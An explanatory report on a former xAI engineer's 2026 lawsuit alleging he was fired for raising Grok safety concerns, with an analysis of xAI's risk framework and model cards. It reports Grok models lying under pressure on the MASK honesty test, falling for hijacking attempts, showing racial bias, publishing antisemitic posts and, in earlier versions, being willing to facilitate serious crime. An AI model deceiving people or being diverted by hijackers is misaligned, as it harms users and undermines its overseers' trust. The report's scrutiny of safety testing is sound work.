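# Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX over his warnings about Grok

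## Devin Kim, xAI and the lawsuit

On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company xAI, sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California. Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 because he kept warning his superiors that Grok, the company's chatbot, lacked adequate safeguards. He accuses the companies of wrongful discharge and of retaliation, which means punishing an employee for doing something the law protects. The case is *Devin Kim v. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp.*, number 26CV495445, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* (Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, 2026), a summary by a California employment law firm with no apparent role in the case.

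No court has tested Kim's allegations. They come from his complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, in which the plaintiff's lawyers argue his side as strongly as they can and the defendants have not yet responded. This account relies on press and legal-trade reports of the complaint. Bellan (2026) worked from a copy of it for TechCrunch in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*. Mekelburg and Arroyo (2026) quoted from it for Bloomberg in *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*. Daniel Wiessner of Reuters also quoted from it in a report that Claims Journal ran as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). All of them asked xAI and SpaceX for comment, and neither company replied immediately.

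### Kim's career

Before xAI, Kim worked at Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies' models. Bellan reported that one project he led there produced training data for systems that detect harmful content. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), a press release from his current employer, the Center for AI Safety, describes him as an engineer on trust and safety systems who worked directly with teams at OpenAI and Meta. So his interest in safety predates his dispute with xAI. Mekelburg and Arroyo summarise his claim that, before he took the job at xAI, he talked to executives about the risks of fast-advancing AI and asked how the company planned to deal with them. So far, his own account is the only evidence of those conversations.

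Kim joined xAI in 2024. Wiessner describes him as one of the initial hires, which slightly overstates how early he joined, since Musk had launched the company the year before with a founding team of twelve. Kim makes the narrower claim that he was among the first members of the post-training team.

Much of the dispute is about post-training, the stage when a developer teaches a language model how to behave. Before that, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of writing to predict text, until it can continue any passage plausibly. The model will then continue instructions for a bomb about as readily as a recipe for soup. In post-training, staff show the model examples of good answers, score the answers it produces, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. They teach it, among other things, what it should refuse to do.

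A developer can also steer a chatbot with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes and doesn't change the model, whereas changing what the model learned in post-training requires more training. When a chatbot misbehaves in public, either the system prompt or the post-training could be at fault, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell which. Kim worked on post-training. Journalists covering the suit have not reported whether he also contributed to Grok's system prompts.

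According to the complaint, Kim rose to a key leadership position within months of arriving. He came to run research tooling, which usually means the software that researchers use to run training experiments and compare the results. In a post on X on 3 October 2025, he described the work in terms of speed, writing that his group had built "some of the world's best systems to accelerate Grok's development". The job put him close to the stage at which safeguards are added to a model, so he would plausibly have noticed if they were missing. No report calls him xAI's head of safety.

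Kim alleges that he was pushed out in the week of 15 September 2025, when he intended to present his safety findings to the company's leadership. According to Bellan's account of the complaint, his supervisor summoned him and proposed that they part ways, without giving him a satisfactory explanation. Kim's post of 3 October opens by announcing, with an exclamation mark, that September was his last month at xAI, and the lines Bellan reproduced don't mention a dismissal. That is weak evidence that he left voluntarily, though a defence lawyer might cite it, because someone who has just lost a job has good reason to sound cheerful about it in public.

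### Musk, Ba and the company

Musk says he set up xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker that he helped to found and later fell out with. He launched xAI in July 2023, Time reported, and the company released Grok at the end of that year. Grok is the name of both xAI's family of models and the chatbot built on them, which also answers questions and makes images on X. Fortune (2024) noted that Musk also said he intended the chatbot to be "anti-woke", in response to what he saw as the missteps of its rivals.

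Kim blames Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who supervised him, rather than Musk. His lawyers say Musk directed xAI to follow the law and put proper safety testing in place. They say Ba ignored those directives, dismissed Kim's concerns and then fired him, because Ba's priority was making xAI the first company to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ba is not a defendant and did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

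Ba came to xAI from the University of Toronto, where he had studied under the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and been an assistant professor, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*, for Fortune, that Ba led both research and safety at xAI. If Nolan's description is right, Kim is accusing the person in charge of safety of rejecting safeguards, and an employee worried about Grok would have had to raise those worries with Ba or with someone above him.

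On 10 February 2026 Ba announced that he was leaving, thanked Musk and wrote that AI systems able to improve themselves could be running within a year. Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that his resignation followed tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the models' performance, as Musk pushed to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has reported a link between Ba's exit and Kim's. Ba was the sixth of the twelve founders to leave, and Mekelburg and Arroyo found that only Musk was left by June. Witnesses to what happened in September 2025 may therefore work at several different companies and have no particular loyalty or hostility to xAI.

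### SpaceX came later

Reports place Kim at xAI throughout, not at SpaceX. Wiessner's report says he was fired from "the SpaceX subsidiary", but xAI became a subsidiary only after his dismissal and before he sued. On 2 February 2026, more than four months after Kim had left, SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, and it acquired Grok and X in the same deal (Fortune, 2026). xAI had bought X in March 2025 in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Kim is suing SpaceX as the current owner of his former employer. Whether SpaceX can be liable for a dismissal that happened before it bought xAI is a separate legal question.

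The purchase also connected the dispute to SpaceX's initial public offering. SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, three days after Kim filed his lawsuit. It raised about $75 billion, more than any company had raised in an initial public offering up to then (Michigan Public, 2026).

### The Center for AI Safety

On 2 June 2026, a week before Kim sued, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, announced him as its president, a new role in charge of research and strategy. The centre is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023, signed by more than 500 prominent people, that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wiessner reported that Kim heads the centre, but its founder, Dan Hendrycks, remains executive director. The announcement describes Kim as joining "from xAI" and doesn't mention how he left or the eight months between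 his leaving and joining the centre.

Hendrycks has his own ties to xAI. He began advising Musk on AI safety when Musk founded the company in 2023, and Fortune (2024) reported that xAI paid him a dollar a year for it. Scale AI, Kim's earlier employer, also took him on as an adviser, for twelve dollars. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's page from a Singapore conference, still listed him as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025, without equity in the company. MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*, an undated profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists both posts. It is unclear whether he held the xAI role in September 2025 or holds it now.

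So Kim's new colleague was advising xAI on safety for at least part of the time when, according to Kim, the company was neglecting it. Neither Bellan nor Wiessner mentioned this when they reported Kim's appointment. The overlap doesn't show much, since a dollar-a-year adviser may see very little of what goes on inside a company. But it makes the centre harder to describe as simply a hostile outsider that hired a critic of xAI.

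The Center for AI Safety appears to have kept quiet about the suit. As of 2 December 2026 its *CAIS Newsroom* listed eight items, beginning with Kim's appointment, and none concerned his case, although in the most recent the centre attacked the safety claims of another developer, Anthropic, ahead of Anthropic's own share offering. Kim kept his post for at least some time, as the centre quoted him as its president in a later release about a new vice president of operations.

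### Timeline

| Date | Event | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Musk launches xAI | Time |
| End of 2023 | xAI releases Grok | Fortune |
| 2024 | Kim joins xAI's post-training team | Bellan |
| March 2025 | xAI buys X | Fortune |
| Summer 2025 | Grok publishes antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler on X; xAI makes changes to it | Nolan |
| Week of 15 September 2025 | Kim intends to present his safety findings; Ba dismisses him (Kim's allegation) | Bellan |
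| 3 October 2025 | Kim posts on X that September was his last month at xAI | Bellan |
| Late 2025 | Sexual images of real people, made with Grok without their consent, flood X | Nolan |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX announces its purchase of xAI | Fortune |
| 10 February 2026 | Ba announces his departure | Nolan |
| 2 June 2026 | The Center for AI Safety names Kim president | Center for AI Safety |
| 9 June 2026 | Kim sues xAI and SpaceX | Claims Journal |
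| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX shares begin trading | Michigan Public |

The press does not appear to have covered any step in the case after the filing. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a ruling, a settlement or a formal answer from either company.

### Why that week?

Kim sued on a Tuesday, and SpaceX's shares began trading that Friday. Every substantial report of the suit mentioned the two events together, including *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) in the Daily Journal, a California legal trade publication. Kim's lawyers do not explain the timing in the accounts by Wiessner, Bellan, and Mekelburg and Arroyo.

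They may have wanted leverage, since a company about to sell shares to the public has reason to want an awkward lawsuit gone. Mekelburg and Arroyo describe xAI as central to the roadshow, the presentations a company gives to investors before listing. The lawsuit had no visible effect on the sale. SpaceX sold more than 555 million shares at $135 each, and the price closed at $160.95 on the first day, up 19%, which valued the company at over $2 trillion.

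A more ordinary explanation fits the dates about as well. Kim's new job had become public only a week earlier, and he may have wanted it settled before suing over the last one. The two explanations could both be true. A court would have to decide why Ba ended Kim's employment in September 2025, before xAI belonged to SpaceX, and neither explanation helps much with that.

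## The warnings Kim says he gave

Kim says he repeatedly told his superiors at xAI that Grok might discriminate against people, spread misinformation and help someone build a weapon. In a 2026 court filing quoted by Wiessner in Claims Journal, his lawyers argue that by neglecting safety xAI "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". Kim may have put it differently in 2024 and 2025, perhaps as a worry about danger rather than law-breaking, and nothing he wrote at the time appears to be public. The difference could matter to the case because the law protects only some kinds of warning.

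Kim has since repeated parts of the story in person. On 16 October 2026 he testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* (SpaceXAI here means xAI). The company skipped the previous hearing and sent a witness to this one only under subpoena, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). Kang (2026) quoted more of Kim's own words in *xAI Safety* for the Korea Daily, but the quotes seem to have been translated from Korean, so their exact wording isn't reliable.

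### Discrimination

The warning described in the most detail concerns racial bias. Kim says that while working on a project at xAI, he found that Grok "tended to discriminate against certain racial groups while favouring others", and that he flagged this to his supervisors in several reports. Mekelburg and Arroyo quoted that description from the lawsuit but did not say which groups Grok favoured, how large the effect was or when Kim reported it.

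Kim also worked on re-evaluating Grok's bias after July 2025, the month Grok made antisemitic posts on X. That may be the same project. If so, he raised the problem in roughly the last two months before he lost his job, just after the posts had given xAI a very public reason to care about it. If he had been raising it since 2024, xAI tolerated the complaint for a long time before firing him, which would weaken the link between the complaint and the firing.

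The harm is easiest to see when someone uses Grok to make decisions about people, such as sorting job applications. Testers usually look for it with matched pairs of prompts. They give the model the same CV twice, once with a name common in one racial group and once with a name common in another, and ask each time whether to interview the candidate. Suppose it recommends an interview for 62 of 100 CVs with one set of names and for 48 of the same 100 with the other. Only the names changed, so either the names or chance produced the gap, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the gap persisted over a few thousand more pairs. Tests for political bias work similarly, swapping the party or the politician, though people disagree more about what an even-handed answer would be.

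Post-training can shrink such a gap. Staff show the model examples in which both versions of the CV get the same answer, and give low scores to answers that differ. Then they have to test it again on material it wasn't trained on, because a model can learn to ignore names and still react to a postcode or a school.

Testers have found similar gaps in many language models, so Kim's finding would not by itself make Grok unusual. The size of the gap and what xAI did after he reported it matter more, but Mekelburg and Arroyo's account covers neither. It also doesn't mention any specific fix he proposed.

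### Misinformation

There is much less information about Kim's warning on misinformation. The Daily Journal listed it among the risks he raised with company leaders, but Wiessner did not mention it, and neither did Mekelburg and Arroyo. Berg (2026), in *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, a short item for the legal news service Law360, named safety and discriminatory bias and then referred to "other risks". It is unclear what sort of falsehood Kim meant, whom he told or what he wanted done about it. His lawyers may have mentioned it only in passing.

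The worry is reasonable for Grok in particular because, unlike most chatbots, it also replies in public on X, where a false answer reaches people who never asked the question.

A developer can test for this before release by asking questions with known answers, including some that rest on a false premise, and counting how often the model is wrong and how often it is confidently wrong. Post-training has a large effect on how often the model is confidently wrong. If staff give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", the model does best by always guessing. If they also deduct *c* points for each wrong answer, guessing raises its expected score only when its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

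This helps less with breaking news, where Grok may be summarising posts it has just looked up. The choice of sources and the system prompt then matter at least as much as post-training, and it isn't known whether Kim had any say over the sources or the prompt.

### Bombs and biological weapons

Kim says he was concerned that Grok could guide users in making bombs or biological weapons. Mekelburg and Arroyo reported this from the complaint, and Kang reported that Kim told the New York councillors the same. His lawyers use the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", which in US federal criminal law includes ordinary bombs.

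Kim says he found racial bias in Grok. His weapons warning, as these journalists tell it, was a fear about what Grok could do, and none of them mentions a test in which it gave him usable instructions. But a model learns to refuse dangerous requests in post-training, so an engineer who could see that hardly anyone was working on that would have reason to worry even without such a test.

A chatbot also needs more testing for help with biological weapons than for help with explosives. Instructions for a crude explosive are not hard to find, so a chatbot mostly saves the bomber time. A biological weapon takes considerable laboratory skill as well as a written recipe, and the fear is that a model could supply some of that skill by answering one practical question after another, as an experienced colleague would. A biological weapon could also kill far more people.

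The easier kind of test measures how often the model complies with dangerous requests, some stated plainly and others disguised as fiction or spread over several messages. But it doesn't show whether the model's answers would help an attacker. To find that out, testers need biologists to grade answers from a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They may also have novices attempt a task with the model's help and compare them with novices who have only a search engine. This takes time and specialists, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

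If the tests go badly, developers can use post-training to make the model refuse more firmly. Many also add a separate filter, a smaller model that reads the request and the draft answer and blocks dangerous ones. Both methods sometimes block a biology student's innocent question, and clever users still get past them.

### Three people out of 200

Kim's requests sound general in the press accounts. He pushed for stronger safeguards and argued that xAI was moving too fast to give safety testing enough weight, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*, which relied on Bellan's report. Wiessner wrote that Kim insisted on "safety mechanisms". Neither account named a test Kim wanted xAI to run or a release he wanted it to delay. The missing detail matters because a supervisor's refusal to run a specific biological-weapons test before a launch would be much easier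 to judge than a supervisor's impatience with hearing that safety should matter more.

Kim was more specific in New York. He testified, according to BKReader, that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was at the company. This is probably the easiest of his claims to check, since xAI must have had staff lists.

The figure depends on whom he counts. An engineer who makes Grok more accurate also reduces misinformation but may not be among the three, and contractors can also run tests. Even so, three people would struggle to cover discrimination, misinformation and biological weapons for a model that its developer kept updating. If the number is roughly right, it supports his general complaint better than anything Ba may have said to him.

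### What Ba allegedly said

Kim says that when he raised safety with Ba, Ba replied that "AI will kill us all anyway". In Kang's account of the October testimony, Kim added that his boss had dismissed AI safety work as useless. Kim's two versions, given four months apart, are much the same. That makes it less likely that his lawyers overstated the story in June, but both versions come from him.

The remark is hard to interpret. People who work on AI, including some who work on safety, joke about the end of the world. The remark would mean little if it was said with a laugh at the end of a long meeting, but it would be damning if it was the actual reason for turning down a request for testing. Mekelburg and Arroyo, who quoted it from the complaint, gave no date or setting and did not mention anyone else who heard it.

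Kim also alleges that Ba said he would rather have an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. This seems the more revealing of the two remarks, because it describes a choice Ba would have faced at work. Safety training can make a model worse at other things. A model trained to refuse questions about killing may also refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a stuck process, and engineers at any AI company will argue over how much of that to accept. If Ba was complaining about a particular filter that blocked too many harmless questions, his view was an ordinary one, but Kim presents it as a general attitude that Ba acted on.

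### Grok Code 1

Kim's best example of Ba acting on it dates from August 2025. Kim alleges that Ba misdescribed a model called "Grok Code 1" to avoid testing that the European Union required, and that Musk had to intervene. The model is presumably Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI released at the end of that month. EU rules for developers of general-purpose AI models had begun to apply on 2 August. AI Directory's brief summary, which credits TechCrunch, also describes Ba trying to avoid EU testing around the model's release. Neither Wiessner nor Mekelburg and Arroyo mentioned the episode.

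A false description could help a developer avoid testing because its duties depend on what kind of model it has built. A company that passes off a powerful new model as a small variation on an old one, for instance, may appear to have fewer duties. It is unclear whether Ba is alleged to have done anything like that, or whom he is alleged to have misled. Misleading a regulator would be far more serious than giving colleagues a convenient label for an internal form. Ba may also have believed his description. Companies had been working under these rules for less than a month, and engineers and lawyers could honestly have disagreed about how they applied to a coding model.

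Unlike Kim's other allegations, this one depends on whether Ba described the model in a certain way and whether Musk stepped in, not on Ba's tone of voice. The alleged events also came only a few weeks before Kim's dismissal. If Kim alerted Musk, Ba would have had an obvious reason to want Kim gone, but it isn't clear that Kim did.

Kang reported another allegation from the October hearing, that the company pressured Kim to bypass safety features. Neither Wiessner nor Mekelburg and Arroyo reported anything like it in June. It could be a new allegation, or it could be the Grok Code 1 allegation slightly reworded in translation. A transcript would help settle this, because skipping a test is different from switching off a safeguard.

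### The week of 15 September

According to Kim, Ba proposed that they part ways just before Kim's planned safety presentation to the leadership. Wiessner wrote that Ba "abruptly fired him", and Kim's lawyers see it the same way. A proposal to part ways can be a polite firing or the start of a negotiation about leaving, so Kim will have to show that he had no real choice.

In Kim's account, the presentation looks like the trigger. For that to be right, Ba must have known about it and at least guessed that it would be critical. That seems likely, though not certain, if Kim was going to address the company's leadership while Ba was his supervisor. It is also unclear who was due to attend. If Musk was, Ba had good reason on Kim's theory to stop the presentation, because Musk would have heard directly that Ba was ignoring his orders. If it was a routine update to people who had already heard his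 criticisms, cancelling it would have achieved very little.

A less sinister explanation is also possible, since a supervisor who has already decided to let someone go may well do it before that person gives a big presentation, to avoid an awkward scene. The dates alone aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from Kim's.

The company came closest to answering Kim at the New York hearing. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who works on government affairs for the company, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations, BKReader reported. She neither confirmed nor denied what Kim says happened. Council Speaker Julie Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying, according to Kang, who did not report any evidence for that. A government affairs manager could easily have missed one engineer's departure a year earlier, but it is more surprising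 that she had not heard of the allegations, which had been in the national press since June.

### Musk as the man who wanted testing

Employees who sue a company often blame the person at the top, but Kim's lawyers say that Ba defied Musk's orders on safety.

This helps Kim in some ways. If Musk had ordered safety testing, then Kim was asking for something that was already company policy, which makes it harder to portray him as an employee imposing his private views on the business. It would also make testifying awkward for Musk. Confirming that he gave the orders would support much of Kim's story, while denying it would mean telling the public that he did not ask for safety testing at a company he had promoted as the safer alternative to OpenAI. He could still avoid this problem by saying that he gave the orders and Ba carried them out.

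But Kim's own evidence weakens this account. If only three of 200 technical employees worked on safety training, it is hard to see how a chief executive who cared about safety failed to notice. Musk could have hired more people to do that work. And if he overruled Ba in August over Grok Code 1, he knew by then that Ba was cutting corners, yet Ba stayed at xAI until February 2026. Kim could reply that Musk was running several companies at once and had left the details to Ba. That may be true, but it makes Musk's commitment to testing seem rather weak.

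In the accounts by Wiessner and by Mekelburg and Arroyo, Kim complains only to supervisors. He may also have gone to Musk himself, or the September presentation may have been his attempt to do so.

### What someone else could confirm

xAI probably holds most of the relevant records, and Kim would normally have lost access to them when he left. The table is a guess at what may exist, based on how companies of this kind usually work.

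| Kim's allegation | Records that might settle it | People who might know, apart from Kim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok favoured some racial groups | His reports to supervisors, test results | Whoever received the reports, colleagues on the project |
| He warned about misinformation | The same reports, if he covered it there | Unclear |
| He warned about bombs and biological weapons | Messages, meeting notes, plans for tests | Post-training staff |
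| Three of 200 technical staff worked on safety training | Staff lists, job descriptions | Most of the technical team |
| Ba misdescribed Grok Code 1 and Musk intervened | Ba's description, Musk's messages, paperwork for the EU | Musk, Ba, compliance staff |
| Musk ordered safety testing | Emails, notes from company meetings | Musk, Ba, other senior staff |
| He was about to present his findings | Slides, a calendar invitation | The people invited |
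| Ba dismissed his concerns in the words alleged | Chat messages, if Ba ever wrote such a thing down | Ba, anyone else in the room |
| Ba ended his employment without a proper explanation | A termination letter, Ba's earlier messages about Kim | Ba, personnel staff |

The slides would be especially useful. If Kim finished them before the meeting with Ba, they would show what he planned to tell the leadership, in words he chose before he had a legal case to support. They might also show whether he was asking for particular tests or making a general case for caution.

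Ba's alleged remarks are the hardest to check. If he made them aloud with nobody else present, a jury would have to choose between Kim's account and Ba's. As of early December 2026, Ba doesn't appear to have given his side publicly.

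## How xAI says it tests Grok for danger

xAI finished its written safety rules, usually called a safety framework, about four weeks before Kim lost his job. In a safety framework, a developer commits in advance to testing for certain dangers and sets the level of risk it will accept. After testing a particular model, it publishes the results in a model card. Both kinds of document come from the company. They are good evidence of what xAI promised and which figures it was willing to publish, but not of what Ba and Kim argued about, because they contain no record of who asked for a test, who resisted it or who approved a release.

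### The draft of February 2025

xAI (2025) published its first *Risk Management Framework* on 20 February, marked as a draft, and promised an update within three months. It named two dangers. One was malicious use, mainly people using Grok to develop weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. The other was loss of control, where a model deceives people or seeks power and its developer can no longer reliably correct it. xAI listed public tests for both dangers, but the limits beside them were placeholders, such as "X%" with 15% as an example.

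The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". In a later version of the framework, dated 30 December, xAI (2025) listed approximate training start dates for each Grok model, giving September 2024 for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. By these dates, the draft covered none of the listed models xAI released while Kim worked there. xAI may still have tested them, but it had no published rule requiring it to.

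### The rules in force when Kim left

xAI (2025) issued the finished framework on 20 August, about three months late. It kept the same two dangers and concentrated on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The most developed part covers biological and chemical weapons. With outside experts, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, xAI identified the steps where an attacker most needs help, such as getting round supply controls, acquiring a pathogen or growing it in a laboratory. A separate AI filter checks conversations for these topics and cuts off the answer if it finds them. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training and instructing Grok to refuse, because outside testers had found its models weaker than professional hackers. xAI judged the nuclear risk acceptable because governments already guard the materials and the secrets.

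xAI set two numerical limits for releasing a model. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions in a biology and chemistry test built with SecureBio, and it had to lie less than half the time on a public honesty test called MASK.

In MASK, testers first put the model in a situation where lying is useful, such as speaking for a company with an embarrassing secret. They then ask it about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what it believes. They count a lie if the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. A model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and still pass.

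That is a generous limit, and MASK may also be the wrong test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the thresholds nearly meaningless as evidence of safety. A version republished a week later added that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control, and that xAI had not replied. The objection seems only partly right. MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure, not whether it would work against its developer, but a developer that can't stop its model from lying has little reason to be confident that it can stop the model from working against it.

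The limits also differ from those of other developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists xAI as one of twelve companies with a published policy. In 2024, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which require a developer to add protection once a model can do something dangerous. xAI's two limits concern how often the model misbehaves, regardless of what it can do.

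xAI did not spell out what would happen if a model failed. In the draft it had written that safeguards were adequate only if the results stayed within the limits. It dropped that sentence in August and kept a passage allowing a release whose benefits outweighed the risks. It also loosened its emergency plans. In the draft it "would immediately notify" the police of an imminent threat, and in August it "may" do so if it thinks this warranted.

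xAI also did not name the person who decides on a release, or the "risk owner" it assigned to each risk. If Ba led both research and safety, as Fortune reported, the risk owners probably answered to him.

xAI also promised in the August framework to let employees report breaches of it anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". That promise covered breaches of the framework, which didn't address racial bias, the subject of Kim's most detailed warning. No press account mentions him using an anonymous channel.

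### Grok 4's late model card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue page on which Microsoft also warned customers that the model had done worse than others in its own safety tests. The model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that other leading developers normally publish one. xAI's answer was that it had tested the model internally, but it gave no details.

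Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the launch reckless. Competitors have been late too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring some weeks before its model card. But six weeks is a long delay for a model that xAI considered the most capable in the world.

xAI conceded in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that earlier versions of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". Kim was working on post-training when xAI built some of those versions, so this admission by a defendant supports his general complaint. xAI wrote that it had since fixed most of the problem. Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, and at most 1% when testers added tricks meant to bypass its safeguards.

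Those figures come from a model with a refusal policy in its system prompt. According to the LessWrong critic, xAI apparently added the instructions against misuse only in late August. If so, the near-zero rates don't describe the Grok 4 that people used in July. They also suggest that xAI relied more on the system prompt, which it could change in minutes, than on safety training. That would fit Kim's claim that very few people worked on safety training. However, instructing a model is a legitimate safeguard, and xAI reported that it worked well.

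xAI called Grok 4's biology skills its "area of highest concern". On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in the laboratory, the model scored 60% through xAI's interface for developers and 71% on the web, against 22.1% for human experts. These are scores with the safeguards removed, so they measure what Grok 4 knows and not what it would tell a stranger. They make Kim's worry about biological weapons reasonable. They don't establish that the safeguards were inadequate.

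Kim also warned about race, but xAI reported no test for racial groups comparable to its test of Grok 4 for political bias. The political test used pairs of questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. A second model scored each pair of answers 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some and 1 for significant bias, and the average was 0.36. xAI may have tested for racial bias privately, and Kim's work on re-evaluating bias suggests that someone there was looking into it.

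### Grok Code Fast 1 fails the honesty test

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, above the 50% limit xAI had set six days earlier.

xAI did not mention the limit. It wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. The LessWrong critic objected that the limit has no exception for coding models. That is true of the limit itself, though the passage about weighing benefits against risks gave xAI some room. Had it relied on that passage openly, its decision would be easier to defend.

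The table compares the two models with the example limits in the February draft.

| Test | What it measures | Example limit in draft | Grok 4 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical virology problems | 15% | 60–71% | 28.7% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the error in a laboratory protocol | 20% | 44–47% | 19.9% |
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 65% | 87–88% | 72.0% |
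| Cybench | Solving hacking challenges | 30% | 43% | 22.5% |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 50% | 43% | 71.9% |
| AgentHarm | Carrying out harmful tasks | None | 14% | 17.0% |
| AgentDojo | Falling for hijacking attempts | None | 2% | 26.9% |

The first four rows look worse for xAI than they are, because it measured those scores with safeguards off, while the draft's limits seem to have been meant for models with safeguards on. The hijacking figure is harder to excuse. In that test, an attacker tries to divert the model from its assigned task to another, such as sending out private data, and more than a quarter of attempts succeeded. This is a practical danger for a model that reads and edits programmers' files.

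Still, the card complicates Kim's allegation that Ba misdescribed "Grok Code 1" to avoid European testing. If "Grok Code 1" was the model the card describes, xAI did test it, with most of the tests it had used on Grok 4. The card doesn't rule out that Ba was trying to avoid some other test, or that xAI ran these because Musk intervened.

### What Europe required

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

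The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. It could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, so a company that skipped a test in August 2025 faced little risk of punishment at first.

Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that the copyright provisions went too far and that other parts of the code would harm innovation. xAI still had to meet the law's requirements on transparency and copyright.

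Grok Code Fast 1 was probably a general-purpose model. xAI built it for coding but acknowledged in the model card that people could use it as a general-purpose chatbot. That acknowledgment is in tension with xAI's reason for discounting the MASK result.

Whether the model owed the extra safety testing is less clear, because xAI gave neither its size nor the computation used to train it. A common estimate of training computation is

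C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, that are active at a time, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. xAI has said only that it trains on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens. With 20 trillion, a model would cross the threshold at about 83 billion active parameters. A fast, cheap coding model might well be smaller than that, though later training adds to the total.

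The start date in xAI's December list raises the possibility that Grok Code Fast 1 grew out of the same initial training as Grok 4. If so, its training total would be much larger, but xAI could have argued that it was a further development of a model already on sale before 2 August 2025. The law gives such models until August 2027 to comply. However, xAI described the model as having its own coding-focused initial training. Whether xAI had to test it at once could therefore have depended on whether it counted as a new model or a variation on an old one. That makes the motive Kim alleges plausible, but people could also have disagreed honestly about the label.

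### What changed after Kim left

xAI dated its next model card, for Grok 4 Fast, 19 September 2025, in the very week when Kim says he was due to present his findings. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company again rated the risk as low. Two months later, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), it reported that the new model answered 5% to 7% of harmful requests, where Grok 4 had answered almost none, though the set-ups may have differed.

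The December framework, which xAI wrote to comply with a new California law on advanced AI, kept both numerical limits and made risk owners responsible for regular audits. xAI (2026) rewrote it on 30 June, three weeks after Kim sued. It now follows the European code, with four categories of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The new version requires a model's risk to be acceptable before public release, which is firmer than anything in the August 2025 version. But xAI removed both numerical limits, so outsiders can no longer tell when a model has failed.

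xAI also removed its promise to protect employees from retaliation. The timing looks bad, but xAI dropped the whole section containing the promise while reorganising the document around the European code, and the document still lists "employee escalation" as a way to discover incidents.

In August, xAI published the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) under its new trading name, SpaceXAI. The company wrote that the model was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. It also reported a score of 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the human experts' score. Because the threshold numbers are missing, readers can't tell whether the threshold is high or depends on something other than this score.

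Other results look much better than in 2025. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in xAI's biology and chemistry tests, and complied with 0.93% of harmful requests overall. But one set of attacks on its safeguards succeeded 3.9% of the time, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. Its dishonesty rate on the MASK test was 1.9%, down from 43%, but xAI had changed the test so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying, so it is unclear how much of the fall reflects greater honesty.

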